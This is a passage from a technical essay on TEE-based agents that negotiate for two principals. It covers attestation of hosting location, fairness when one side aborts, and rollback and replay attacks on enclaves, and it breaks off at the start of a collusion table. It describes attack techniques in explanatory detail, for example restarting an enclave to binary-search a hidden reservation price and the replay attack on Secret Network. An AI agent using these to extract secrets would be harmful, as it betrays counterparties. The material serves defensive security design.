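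Google's and Microsoft's evidence each covers only one company's machines. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company provide such evidence in a standard format. The company keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a statement that a particular server is in it. The server's identifier appears in its attestations, and Alice checks that it matches the one in the signed statement. If the company sells the server, the company resets the identifier, so the old statement no longer applies.

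Intel has published the specification, but its tools had not shipped in the first half of 2026, and Flashbots knew of no timetable for deployment. When Google's registry appeared, Flashbots said it would prefer Intel's approach but adopted the registry because it was available. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found no announcement of an equivalent for AMD's chips.

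The Proof of Cloud registry is for hosts that can't or won't sign anything. An alliance of companies that use TEEs runs the registry and sends people to check that a given server is where its host claims. In the first half of 2026, only these in-person checks were operating. The alliance also planned cryptographic evidence and continuous monitoring, but it had not yet opened its public log to searches. Sending a witness to each processor is slow, though it might suit two companies that plan to deal with each other for years.

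Data Center Execution Assurance, the design that Rezabek and colleagues propose, also checks the software underneath the enclave. Suppose Bob rents a bare-metal server from a cloud:

1. As the server starts, its TPM records the firmware, hypervisor and other host software. The TPM has a signing key that works only if this software is the approved version, and the cloud certifies that the TPM is its own.
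2. Bob's enclave puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its Intel attestation.
3. Alice sends fresh random numbers and gets back two signed reports, one from the enclave and one from the TPM.
4. She checks both signatures, the hash and the random numbers. The two reports also cover some of the same software, so she checks that those measurements agree.

The checks in step 4 are meant to stop Bob from running the enclave at home while passing along TPM reports from a server he rents. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that the design prevents this, and have built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. The prototype doesn't cover AMD, whose SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record software loaded after start-up. So the form of location assurance that protects best against a malicious hypervisor doesn't yet work on the AMD chips that Mior and Skyfall attack.

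Intel's endorsement and a plain lookup in Google's registry show who owns a machine, but not which hypervisor it is running. That is probably enough if Bob rents an ordinary virtual machine and the cloud manages everything beneath it. If he rents bare metal, Alice should also ask for evidence about the host's software.

All of these methods depend on the provider's records. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots post, points out that a dishonest provider could let a listed server leave the building without resetting it. The server would keep producing attestations that appear to come from the data centre until the provider's statement expired or someone corrected the inventory. Someone who stole a server could exploit the same delay.

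### Does this only move the trust to the cloud?

If an attestation is convincing only when a well-known cloud provider vouches for the building that houses the hardware, Alice seems to be trusting the company the hardware was meant to protect her from. A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked its author whether the conclusion was that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that a cloud's data centre keeps attackers from getting it.

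For Alice and Bob, the reply is mostly right, because Bob gains by cheating her and a cloud provider doesn't. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. That argument is strong for a deal worth a few hundred dollars but weaker for one worth millions, because a single employee with access to the servers might accept a bribe even though the company would lose by it.

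The objection does show that Alice may need less hardware than she thinks. Amazon's Nitro system isolates programs without encrypting their memory, and Amazon itself signs the attestations. Nitro does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. But if both sides trust Amazon, each can use its signature to verify what code the other is running, and one signature is easier to check than a chain of evidence from a chip maker and a cloud. A TEE adds protection against staff who can reach the host's software but not the hardware, as long as the firmware has no unpatched flaw.

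A government can also order a host to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get physical access to a server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats quieter methods, such as national security letters, as the greater concern. These letters are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. They are evidence that such orders can stay secret. They are weaker evidence that a host could be forced to break an enclave, because a power to demand records does not obviously include a power to make a company alter its software.

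The post describes a worse case in which a government compels both the cloud and the chip maker. The cloud could intercept the enclave's traffic, and the chip maker could hand over the keys of individual processors, if it has kept them. The post calls the handover of keys speculative. The government would need help from both companies, but with it could defeat the protection entirely.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on TEE attestation at Google before moving to Apple, sees a more modest purpose for the technology. In remarks the post quotes, she says that trying to remove the host from the set of trusted parties is a mistake, and that the real purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. On this view, a TEE in a data centre makes secret access harder but not impossible.

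How much legal compulsion matters depends on who the principals are. A government is unlikely to care whether Alice opens her disk to Bob. It might care a great deal about a negotiation between a domestic arms manufacturer and a foreign buyer, in which case a cloud under its jurisdiction is not a neutral host. With a duplicated program, adding a second cloud in another country doesn't keep the strategies secret, because each machine holds both strategies and either government could demand the copy in its jurisdiction. With separate programs, each side can rent from a cloud in a country it trusts, and an order against Bob's host exposes only what Bob's enclave holds. But the same order could also force Bob's host to forge an attestation, so Alice has to decide whether she trusts his choice of country as well as cloud.

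## What happens if one side stops partway through?

Bob can also cheat without forging anything. Whoever runs a machine can switch it off or block its messages, and no TEE prevents this. If Bob does so after he gets what he wanted but before Alice gets what she wanted, Alice loses even though both enclaves followed their programs.

An *abort* happens when a party leaves before the session finishes. A session has *fairness* if, whenever one side gets the result, the other side gets it too. Many secure computation protocols offer less. *Fairness in an Unfair World*, by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, describes a weaker standard called *security with abort*, under which a cheat can see the result first and then decide whether the other side gets it. In the paper's auction example, Alice is the first to learn that she has lost, so she breaks off, blames the network, and comes back with a bid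 just above the winning one.

### The last message

Suppose Alice and Bob run the coin toss for the message format on ordinary computers. After they exchange commitments, one of them has to reveal their bit first. If Alice goes first, Bob learns the result before she does, and he reveals his bit only if the coin favours his format. If he goes silent and Alice settles the matter by tossing a coin of her own, Bob gets his format three times out of four overall.

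Swapping the order only gives Alice the same advantage. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties removes the problem completely. At every point, each side has a default output, the bit it would settle on if the other side stopped now. The two defaults are independent before the first message and must agree by the end, so some message must make them more likely to match. Suppose Bob is about to send that message. He can check his own default first. If it is the bit he wants, he sends the message and then quits. If it isn't, he quits without sending it. This strategy biases the bit that Alice ends up with.

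Cleve also showed that if honest players always agree and the protocol has r rounds, some cheat can shift the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). That is 10 percentage points for a single round and about 1.2 for ten rounds. More rounds help, as in a protocol Cleve described that tosses many coins and takes the majority, so Bob can spoil only one of them by quitting. A small bias may be tolerable in a coin toss, but many results can't be divided up so easily, such as whether Bob has the key to Alice's disk.

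### What a clock adds

Pass and colleagues point out that Cleve's result still applies to secure processors without trusted clocks, so such processors can't provide fairness for every kind of computation. The host controls every message, and an enclave without a clock can't distinguish a late message from one that will never arrive.

If both sides have an enclave with a clock that its host can't adjust, a slightly weakened form of fairness is possible. The two enclaves exchange inputs and compute the result, but neither shows it to its owner yet. Both set a release time far in the future, such as round 1,024. They then send each other acknowledgements, and each enclave halves its release time whenever it receives one, first to round 512, then to 256, and so on. If nobody interferes, once each enclave has received ten acknowledgements, the release time is round 1, which has already passed,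 so both owners get the result.

Suppose Bob lets his enclave receive Alice's fifth acknowledgement and then blocks all of his enclave's outgoing messages. His release time is now round 32. Alice's enclave has received only four acknowledgements, so her release time is round 64. Bob gets the result first, but he can't stop Alice from getting it, because her enclave already holds it and will release it in round 64. Pass and colleagues state the general guarantee in their conference slides. If one side learns the result at time t, the other learns it by time 2t.

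For the two disks, this works only if each enclave holds the other side's key. If Bob's enclave holds the only key to his disk, he can switch it off just before it opens the disk, and a timer in Alice's enclave won't help her. If her enclave already has his key, she can wait and then open the disk without him, provided he can't change the key in the meantime. Exchanging keys therefore protects Alice better against a shutdown, but it also puts her own key in a machine Bob possesses, where a successful attack on the memory would reveal it to him.

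Starting at 1,024 also lets Bob quit after the first acknowledgement and still get the result at round 512, which is under nine minutes if a round lasts a second. Pass and colleagues therefore start from a far larger number. With 2 to the power of 40 one-second rounds, the first release time is about 35,000 years away, so quitting early gets Bob nothing he can use. But he can still quit in the middle. If he stops when his release time is down to 4,096 seconds, he gets the result after 68 minutes and Alice gets it after 137. Choudhuri and colleagues object to this because the cheating party chooses the length of the delay and can stretch it to hours.

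How much a delay matters depends on the result. *Hidden ∆-fairness* (Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two investors who compare their secret analyses and trade only if they agree. The investor who gets the result first gets the better price, and if the market closes before the other gets it, the other can't trade at all. The paper proposes hiding the timetable. The enclaves secretly pick the starting delays and how fast they shrink, and toss a coin to decide which side is ahead.

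In the worked example, trading ends at round 6. A cheat who quits in round 2 has one round left to wait, while the other investor has 16, so only the cheat can trade. If he had quit a round earlier, neither could have traded in time, and if he had quit a round later, both could have. He can't see the delays, so he doesn't know which round to quit in, and half the time the other investor has the shorter wait. Cheating is therefore risky, though it can still succeed.

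All of this assumes the enclave has a reliable clock. In 2017, Choudhuri and colleagues wrote code to use Intel SGX's trusted time, but left that code out of their tests because the services that provide trusted time weren't active.

### A clock on only one side

If only one party has an enclave, giving it a clock isn't enough to guarantee fairness. Pass and colleagues prove this for contract signing, where Alice and Bob want to swap signatures. In outline, suppose a fair protocol exists. Whoever sends the last message gains nothing by sending it, so they could stop just before and still get the other's signature. By fairness, the other side must then be able to finish too, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and eventually to all of them. Each side could then obtain the other's signature without any communication, which would be forgery.

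The argument fails when both sides have enclaves with clocks, because each message removed lengthens the possible wait. After enough removals, the wait is so long that the signature never arrives in practice, so there is no contradiction. If only Alice has an enclave, the argument works. Bob's part of the protocol runs on an ordinary computer, so he can skip a wait of a thousand rounds by setting his clock forward, and the waits can't build up.

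The theorem rules out fairness for computations in general. Some particular computations escape it, and the coin toss is one. Say Bob has the enclave, with a clock, and Alice has an ordinary computer. The enclave tosses the coin and sends it to Alice in encrypted form in round 3, but shows it to Bob only in round 4. If nothing has reached her by the end of round 3, she tosses a coin of her own. Bob can still block the message, but he has to decide before he knows what it contains, so blocking it doesn't shift the odds. (The formal proof also needs the trusted authority from the single-enclave protocol.)

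### When the mediator's host takes sides

With a shared mediator and a neutral host, fairness is simple to achieve. The enclave computes the result, and the host delivers a copy to each side. Once Alice and Bob have submitted their strategies, the mediator can finish without them, so neither can stop the other from getting the result.

A host who is secretly on Bob's side can deliver Bob's copy of the result and block Alice's. If the mediator carries out the result itself, the host can let through the command that opens Alice's disk and block the one that opens Bob's. Having the enclave hold back Bob's copy until Alice confirms that hers has arrived doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can withhold the confirmation once she has the result.

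Pass and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their theorem appears to cover it, because Bob and a friendly host together amount to one party with an enclave facing another without one. So no mediating program can guarantee fairness in general when its host has taken a side, even if the enclave is unbroken and has a perfect clock. Alice would have to bring in something from outside.

### Releasing the result in public

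Choudhuri and colleagues use a *public bulletin board*, a log on which anyone can post and from which nobody can delete. Whoever posts gets a proof of posting that others can check. With an enclave on each side, their protocol goes roughly like this:

1. Alice and Bob each pick half of a random release token and half of an encryption key, and give them to their own enclaves. The enclaves exchange these halves in encrypted form.
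2. Alice and Bob compute the result together in encrypted form, so that only the enclaves can decrypt it.
3. They send each other their halves of the token.
4. One of them posts the complete token on the board. Each enclave decrypts the result only after seeing proof that the token is there.

If Bob quits after step 2, he doesn't have Alice's half of the token, so nobody gets the result. If he takes her half in step 3 and keeps his own, he still has to post the complete token before his enclave will decrypt anything. Alice can then find it on the board and give the proof to her enclave. This is full fairness, with no factor of two. It doesn't need a clock, but it does need a deadline after which the enclaves accept no more postings. Once Alice has sent her half, she has to keep watching the board until that deadline.

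Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that the public logs of website security certificates could serve as the board in place of a blockchain, with the token hidden inside a request for a free certificate. Their test system used Bitcoin's test network, and its enclaves accepted a posting only after seeing six consecutive blocks, which takes about an hour on the main Bitcoin network. Someone could forge the proof of posting by computing the blocks privately. Choudhuri and colleagues put the cost at about $28,000 per block in July 2017, or $168,000 for six, so a result worth much more than that could tempt someone to try. A trusted clock would help by making the forger finish within a time limit.

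Alice and Bob can usually skip the wait. After swapping tokens, they can send each other the pieces of a second key that decrypts the result directly, and go to the board only if one of them stops. They compute the result by cryptography outside the enclaves, so someone who breaks an enclave can destroy fairness but can't read the inputs. But Bayreuther and colleagues cite a later attack that removes fairness if the cryptographic part doesn't guarantee a correct result.

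With a board, a single shared enclave can also be fair to both sides. *LucidiTEE* (Sinha, Gaddam and Kumaresan, 2019) showed that two parties with a shared ledger need only one enclave between them, so a customer with an ordinary phone can get a fair exchange with a company that has the hardware. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version, in which, say, Bob hosts the enclave. The enclave computes the result and gives him a copy encrypted for Alice, which might contain the key to his disk. It gives him his own result only after he proves that he has posted Alice's copy on a blockchain she can read.

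Bob can still refuse to post, but then he gets nothing either. Alice and Bob do need a blockchain that both can read and are willing to trust, and companies that avoid public blockchains may not have one. Gaddam and colleagues designed their protocol for groups of companies in which each pair shares a private blockchain but no single blockchain includes every company.

### Making it expensive to leave

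A deposit, by contrast, only makes Bob lose money if he leaves, and doesn't get Alice the result. *Cloak* (2021), which describes a system for joint computation on blockchains, uses *financial fairness* to mean that honest parties never lose their deposits without getting their outputs.

Suppose each enclave keeps only its own side's key, and Bob switches off his enclave after Alice's disk has opened. He gains the usual 2 from defecting, so the deposit has to be larger than that. The two sides can reduce the deposit needed by opening the disks a tenth at a time. If the payoffs divide evenly, each completed stage is worth 0.3 to each side, and a stage in which only Alice's disk opens is worth 0.5 to Bob. If he cheats early, Alice's agent stops cooperating and he gets only 0.1 for each remaining stage. He gains from cheating only in the last stage, where it gets him an extra 0.2.

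He still needs a reason not to take that 0.2. Without one, Alice expects him to cheat in the last stage and does the same. The ninth stage then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation there and in every earlier stage. A deposit slightly above 0.2 prevents this, whereas the undivided deal needed one above 2.

Someone also has to decide which side stopped. If Alice says Bob's message never came, he can reply that she threw it away. A program on a blockchain can settle this by requiring both sides to post their moves there before a deadline and taking the deposit of whoever doesn't. But it would also take Bob's deposit if he missed the deadline only because his connection failed.

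Choosing the size of the deposit is the harder problem. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that the deposit has to exceed the value of the result to a party who alone has it, and that in many cases nobody can determine that value. Alice can see in the table of payoffs that Bob gains 2, but she has no such table for a merger or an invention.

When one side of the exchange is a payment, the agents can sometimes do without a deposit. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a standard that lets AI agents pay for online services. In the seven months after its launch in May 2025, x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth about $24 million, an average of roughly 24 cents each. Either side can lose under x402. The service does the work before the payment is final, so it may never get paid. It sends the answer only after the payment is confirmed, so it can also take the money and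 send nothing.

In the proposed alternative, Alice's agent sets money aside for a job, and Bob's enclave does the work. The enclave encrypts the answer with a secret number and sends it along with an unfinished signature for the payment. Alice's side approves the payment, but Bob can collect it only by using the secret number to finish the signature. Anyone who compares the finished signature with the unfinished one can work out that number, so once Bob collects the money on the blockchain, Alice can decrypt the answer. If Bob never replies, Alice gets her money back after a time limit. The two sides normally settle directly and use the blockchain only when one of them stops responding. For a payment of 24 cents, using the blockchain could easily cost more than the payment itself.

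### A coordinator for swaps

IPTF's *TEE-Coordinated Private Atomic Swap*, a design from a group that works on private transactions on Ethereum, uses a shared enclave to release both traders' secrets at once. Alice has dollars on one blockchain and Bob has bonds on another. Each locks up their asset so that only the other can claim it, and only with secret values from the person who locked it. If Alice gave Bob her secrets first, he could take the dollars and keep the bonds.

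Alice and Bob both send their secrets to an enclave. It checks the secrets against what each side has locked, then publishes both sets in a single transaction. The host can block that transaction but can't let half of it through. If the transaction never appears, Alice and Bob each take back their own asset after 48 hours. The enclave never holds the keys needed to spend either asset.

The walkthrough describes the worst case as censorship, not theft, but IPTF's longer account of the same design describes a way to steal. Someone who has broken the enclave can give Alice's secrets to Bob and withhold his from her. Bob can then claim the dollars and, when the time is up, take back his bonds, which IPTF calls "effective theft". A rule that rejects one-sided announcements doesn't prevent this, because the secrets are visible while the transaction is waiting for approval. IPTF suggests requiring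 a deposit from the enclave's operator but hasn't built this. For now it relies on institutions having contracts and being able to go to court.

A drawback of the refund is that both assets stay frozen until the lock expires. The lock must last longer than the slower blockchain takes to finalize a transaction. That takes hours on some Ethereum networks but seven days on others, where a 48-hour lock would be too short.

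A long lock also lets Bob gain at Alice's expense. Suppose the bonds and the dollars are each worth 100 when both sides lock them, and Alice sends her secrets immediately. Unless the coordinator sets a short deadline, Bob can watch the market before he sends his. If the bonds rise to 104, he lets the swap lapse and keeps them, and if they fall to 96, he completes it. This breaks no rules, but it means Alice gets the bonds only when their price has fallen.

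### When does leaving pay?

Abort is one more move in the game, and what it earns Bob depends on what Alice's agent does next. The *default action* is what an agent does if the session ends without a result. Suppose the two enclaves use the halving protocol, each holding the other side's key. If Alice's agent has to act without a result, it can either keep her disk shut or open it anyway. Bob's payoffs are then:

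| | Alice's default is to keep her disk shut | Alice's default is to open it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob finishes the session** | 3 | 3 |
| **Bob leaves before the enclaves exchange keys** | 1 | 5 |
| **Bob leaves during the countdown** | About 3 | About 3 |

If the disk is shut by default, Bob loses 2 by leaving early and gains only a head start by leaving late. If it is open by default, he should leave every time. The open default rewards him for having a bad connection, though it may look like a courtesy to people who have one. But with the disk shut by default, an honest failure leaves both sides with 1 instead of 3.

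A default can even make the bias in Cleve's result harmless. In the toss for the message format, a win is worth 2 and a loss 1. When Alice responded to Bob's silence by tossing again, he averaged 1.75 and she averaged 1.25. If she instead uses her own format whenever he goes silent, he gains nothing by quitting after a loss, because he gets her format either way. Both then average 1.5 again. Cleve's theorem still holds, but Bob can now bias the toss by quitting only towards Alice's format, which he doesn't want.

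In a negotiation, the default also has to cover what happens if Bob comes back. If both sides see the halfway price of 70 before the sale of Alice's data set goes through, Bob, who would have paid 80, can work out that her minimum is 60. He can then leave, blame the network, and submit 60 as his maximum in a new session. The price drops to 60, and he doubles his gain from 10 to 20, much like the bidder in the auction.

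Alice could threaten never to deal with anyone who leaves. Bob has little reason to believe her, because she would still want to sell him the data after he left. He can believe the threat if it comes from an agent whose code he has checked, since the agent will refuse even if Alice regrets it. But if Bob dropped out because the network really did fail, Alice loses a sale that would have earned her 10. A better default is to keep the old price, so that Bob can come back and buy at 70 but not at 60. He then gains nothing by leaving, and the two can still complete the deal after an accident, as long as the agent has stored the price.

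## What happens if a machine fails or is restarted from an old state?

The price Alice's agent stored protects her only if the agent still has it after a restart. A host can stop an enclave on purpose, and even an honest host loses its enclaves in a power cut, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Ekiden* (2018).

An enclave loses its memory when it stops. To survive a restart, it *seals* its state, meaning it encrypts the state with a key the host can't get and leaves the file on the host's disk. The host can't read or change a sealed file, but it can keep an old copy and later give that to the enclave. The enclave then resumes from the old state with no record of what happened after the copy was made, which is called a *rollback*.

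### How often each design works

*Liveness* is the guarantee that a session eventually finishes. Suppose that each machine works 99% of the time and that machines fail independently:

| | What has to work | Available | Down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared mediator** | Its one machine | 99% | 88 hours |
| **Paired enclaves** | Both machines | 98.01% | 174 hours |
| **Mediator with two replicas** | Either machine | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
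| **Separate programs, two replicas each** | One machine on each side | 99.98% | 105 minutes |

These figures cover accidental failures, but not Bob switching off his machine on purpose. They are also too optimistic if both replicas are in the same building, because one power failure could stop both.

Replicating a mediator puts both sides' strategies on two machines, which makes a leak more likely. With separate programs, Alice can run a second copy of her program on another machine of her own, so her strategy never reaches a machine that Bob or an outsider controls.

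The duplicated program already has both strategies on two machines, but it is available only 98% of the time because each enclave carries out only its own side's half. If each enclave held the keys to both disks, either could finish alone once they had exchanged inputs.

### Running one mediator on two machines

Two replicas have to agree on which inputs to use. If Bob sends a maximum of 80 to one replica and 65 to the other, and Alice's minimum is 60, the halfway rule gives a price of 70 on one machine and 62.50 on the other. The replicas also need the same keys, or the remaining replica won't be able to decrypt a strategy that Alice encrypted for the one that failed.

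The hardest part of running two replicas is preventing them from producing different outcomes. A replica that stops receiving messages from its partner can't determine whether the partner has crashed or only the connection has failed. If it continues alone, both replicas may toss the coin that decides the message format and get different results. If it waits, the second machine hasn't improved liveness.

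Ekiden, a system for running blockchain programs on private data, solves this by dividing the work between three groups of machines. *Compute nodes* run the programs in enclaves but keep nothing that the system can't afford to lose. *Consensus nodes*, which don't need TEEs, maintain a blockchain that stores the program's state in encrypted form. A committee of further enclaves holds the keys. Adapted to Alice and Bob, a session would go roughly like this:

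1. Alice and Bob encrypt their strategies with the mediator's public key and send them to a compute node.
2. The node loads the strategies and the latest state from the blockchain into an enclave, which gets the decryption keys from the committee.
3. The enclave computes the result and sends it to Alice and Bob, encrypted with a fresh key.
4. Once they confirm that it has arrived, the enclave sends the new state to the blockchain, with a hash of the state it started from. The consensus nodes reject the update if the stored state has changed in the meantime.
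5. When the enclave sees proof that the blockchain accepted the update, it releases the key to the result.

If the enclave crashes, another compute node can take over from the state on the blockchain. If two enclaves finish, the blockchain accepts the first update and rejects the second, so Alice and Bob can open only one result. A crash can therefore delay the session but not change it, as long as the blockchain, the committee and at least one compute node keep working.

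The enclave should deliver the encrypted result before it updates the blockchain, because otherwise a crash could lose the result for good. It should let the host read the result only after the blockchain accepts the update. Otherwise, the host could look at the result and then restart from the old state.

The committee limits the damage if someone breaks into an enclave. Each member holds only a share of the long-term key. The committee gives compute nodes keys that soon expire, and limits how many each node can get in a given period. Oasis Protocol Project's *An Implementation of Ekiden on the Oasis Network* describes an updated version of the design that still separates computing from record-keeping.

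The record has to be available too. If it sits on three machines, each up 99% of the time, and at least two have to work, it is available 99.97% of the time. A mediator with two replicas that depends on this record is available about 99.96% of the time. Its downtime is about three and a half hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if it didn't depend on the record, but still far less than for a single machine.

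### Searching for the best reply

An enclave has *state continuity* if it resumes in the state it was in when it stopped. *Chimera* (2026), which describes a recovery method for groups of enclaves, notes that TEEs still don't guarantee this. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a TEE protects a program only while it is running, and that someone can replace its stored state once the power is off. The enclave can't detect a rollback by inspecting the sealed file, because an old file is just as genuine as a new one.

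Rollback can also expose secrets. *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (Brandenburger, Kapitza and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an enclave that runs a sealed-bid auction. The host makes the enclave evaluate the auction, resets the enclave, and has it evaluate again whenever a new bid arrives. By comparing the results, the host learns about bids it can't decrypt.

Bob could do the same to Alice if he hosted the mediator. Suppose her minimum price for the data set is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The mediator takes one offer from Bob and answers "deal" or "no deal". Bob saves the mediator's state just after Alice submits her minimum. He then makes an offer, reads the answer, blocks all outgoing messages, and restarts the mediator from the saved state.

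Each answer halves the range of prices that could be the seller's minimum, so the buyer needs only ten answers to find it, as he could with yes-or-no questions to an auditor. If her minimum is 60, he gets "deal" at 511, 255, 127 and 63, "no deal" at 31, 47, 55 and 59, then "deal" at 61 and 60. He restarts once more, offers 60, and lets this run finish.

Alice sees only one session, with one offer that exactly matches her minimum. Bob, who would have paid 80, keeps the whole gain of 20. Her program was safe to publish because Bob would have to guess her minimum, but restarting the mediator gives him as many guesses as he wants.

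*ODYSSEY* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *execution-replay attack*. In its example, a bidder privately tests higher and higher bids until one just beats the highest rival bid.

How much Bob gains from restarting depends on the rule. If the two sides had fixed a price of 70 in advance, he could learn only whether Alice accepts it, however often he restarted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he already knows that delegating is his best reply to a partner who delegates.

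The coin toss for the message format is much more vulnerable. Bob can restart the mediator until the coin favours his format, which takes two tosses on average. He then gets 2 every time and Alice gets 1, instead of each averaging 1.5. A default that gives Alice her own format when Bob goes silent doesn't help, because she never sees the tosses he discards.

### A search on a real network

In *SGXonerated*, Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024) built such an attack against Secret Network, the privacy blockchain that WireTap later broke into. They changed only the ordinary software around the enclave, without breaking the enclave itself. This let them save the enclave's stored data, run a transaction privately and restore the data afterwards.

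To find out how many tokens someone owned, they simulated sending that person more. The token program rejects a transfer that would push a balance above the largest number it can store, so the success or failure of each transfer showed whether the balance was above or below a certain level. A balance can have 2^128 different values, but 128 simulated transfers were enough to find the exact balance. They didn't need many tokens of their own, because they could inflate their simulated account by restoring old balances.

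In a similar search against a currency exchange on the network, each step took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, Bob would need four seconds to find Alice's minimum, and she would probably blame the delay on the network.

Secret Network's documentation had listed such replays among "theoretical attacks". After Jean-Louis and colleagues reported their replay attack, the developers made the enclave check that the blockchain had accepted a transaction before running it. The enclave still didn't check that the data it loaded from the host's disk was current, so some rollbacks remained possible.

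AI agents can cause similar trouble without any enclave. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints and restore them after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that in tests with Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model, all ten restored runs committed an action twice, while none of ten runs without checkpoints did. In the paper's payment example, the restored agent writes the request again with a new reference number, so the payment service can't recognise it as a duplicate.

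### Who can rerun a session?

Only the host can restart a shared mediator from an old state. A neutral host has no reason to do this, but Bob does if he is the host, and so does a host who is secretly on his side.

With a duplicated program, both principals can exploit restarts, because each has a machine that can decrypt the other's strategy. Bob could wait for Alice's encrypted strategy before sending his own. He would then try different replies in his own enclave, restarting it from the same state each time, and send her the one that worked best. Alice's machine would receive nothing unusual.

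Moving the enclaves to a cloud helps less here than it does against attacks on memory modules. Jean-Louis and colleagues note that an ordinary cloud customer could carry out their attack without physical access or control of the hypervisor. Neither proof that the machine is in a data centre nor an attestation would reveal the attack, since the approved code is running.

With separate programs, Bob's machine never holds Alice's strategy, so restarting it doesn't help him search for her minimum. Whoever hosts Alice's agent could restart it and let Bob make another offer, but this isn't a threat if she hosts it herself.

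However, each principal can make their own agent forget a promise by rolling it back. Alice's agent might sell Bob the only copy of the data set and promise never to sell it again. If she restores the agent to its state from the day before the sale, it can sell the data set to someone else with the same promise. Separate programs therefore protect secrets from rollback better than they protect promises.

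### What the formal models assume

The security proofs of Pass and colleagues don't cover machine failures or restarts from an old state. Martinico and Kohlweiss explain that the proofs assume an enclave keeps its state between calls and the host can't erase or tamper with it. They also describe a weaker model from earlier work, in which the attacker can resume an enclave from any state it has ever been in. The attacker can also continue from the same state in two different ways, which is called a *fork*.

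Martinico's thesis, *Trusted Execution for Private and Secure Computation* (2025), first proves that Steel, a protocol that lets a cloud server compute only certain functions of private data, is secure in the standard model. It then shows that rollback attacks, which that model leaves out, make Steel insecure. The results of Pass and colleagues about the shared and duplicated designs likewise apply only to enclaves whose memory the host can't rewind.

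Martinico and Kohlweiss also sketch a fix. The enclave keeps a hash of its latest state in storage that the host can't alter, and won't run if the state it receives doesn't match the hash. A host that attempts a rollback then only stops the enclave, which it could have done anyway. But real hardware has to provide that storage, and an accident can also stop the enclave, even when the host is honest.

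### Defences and what they cost

A *monotonic counter* is a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time the enclave saves its state to a file, it raises the counter and puts the new value in the file. After a restart, it accepts only a file whose number matches the counter. If the power fails after the counter has gone up but before the file is saved, no file matches and the enclave can't resume. Saving the file first would avoid this, but the host could then cut the power between the two steps and choose between the old file and the new one.

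Intel's SGX has offered such counters, but Brandenburger and colleagues decided against them because they were often too slow and made crash recovery harder. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) says commercial TEEs rarely offer them. A counter also ties the enclave to one machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes moving the counter's value with the enclave, but that requires the old machine to be working.

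An *external log* keeps the record outside the host's control, as in Ekiden. The enclave can't finish while the log is unreachable, and it may have to wait for proof that an entry is permanent. On a blockchain like Bitcoin, it must wait long enough to rule out blocks forged in private. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, where the attacker has a quarter of the network's computing power, the enclave waits for 80 blocks, which takes over 13 hours at Bitcoin's usual pace. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that enclaves shouldn't rely on blockchains that can reverse recent entries.

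A log run by a fixed group of machines is much faster. Yang and colleagues' prototype handled transactions in about half a second with three machines on a wide-area network. It also lets users choose which machines run their transactions, while the others only record the results. Alice and Bob could therefore keep a widely copied record without giving every machine access to their strategies.

Other systems protect the stored data itself. *Rollbaccine* (2025) copies a virtual machine's disk writes to other machines, and the program waits only for writes it has marked as having to survive a crash. Keshavarzi and colleagues describe how a group of machines can recover without counters or permanent storage, as long as rollbacks don't happen too often.

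Alice and Bob can also fix all the inputs before the mediator runs, so that the host has nothing to vary. Yang and colleagues recommend settling the order of all transactions before running any of them. In the shared mediator's protocol, Alice's final "ok" could include a hash of both encrypted strategies, and the mediator could refuse to run on any others. It could derive the coin flip from random numbers that both sides submitted. Bob could then restart the mediator as often as he liked and always get the same answer. However, Alice has to be online after Bob submits, and they have to start again if anything changes. This method also doesn't work for a negotiation in which Bob chooses his next offer after seeing Alice's reply.

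With *one-use keys*, the enclave creates a new decryption key for each session, never saves it, and deletes it after giving one answer. If the enclave stops, nobody can decrypt Alice's strategy again to rerun it. This protects against restarts from old files, but not against DDRop, which feeds stale memory to an enclave while it is running.

With one-use keys, any interruption ends the session for good, and each agent falls back on its default action. For a short session, the loss is small. If 1% of sessions fail and both agents then defect, each side averages 2.98 in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 3. But an agent that has to run for 100 days on a machine with a 1% chance of restarting each day has only about a 37% chance of reaching the end, so it needs a counter or a log.

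Alice also has to limit her retries. If Bob hosts the mediator, he can read an answer, stop the machine and blame a power cut. If she then submits the same minimum to a new session, he gets another answer. Three such failures narrow her minimum from 1,024 possibilities to 128. If an honest host's machine works 99% of the time, three independent failures in a row would happen about once in a million attempts, so after the third she should look for another host.

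## Who could collude, and against whom?

Bob would need help to carry out many of the attacks described so far on a machine he doesn't control. The host could break into the enclave for him, the chip vendor could certify a fake one, or the author of the agreed program could hide a flaw in it. Alice and Bob could also collude with each other against their customers.

### Who could help Bob cheat

The table lists what Bob can do to Alice by colluding with one partner. "Read" means learning her strategy, "bias" means changing the outcome in his favour, and "withhold" means getting the result while she doesn't. The table assumes that both sides rent their machines, that hosts can break into their own hardware, and that the enclaves do not restart from an old state.

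| Bob's partner | Shared mediator | Duplicated program | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
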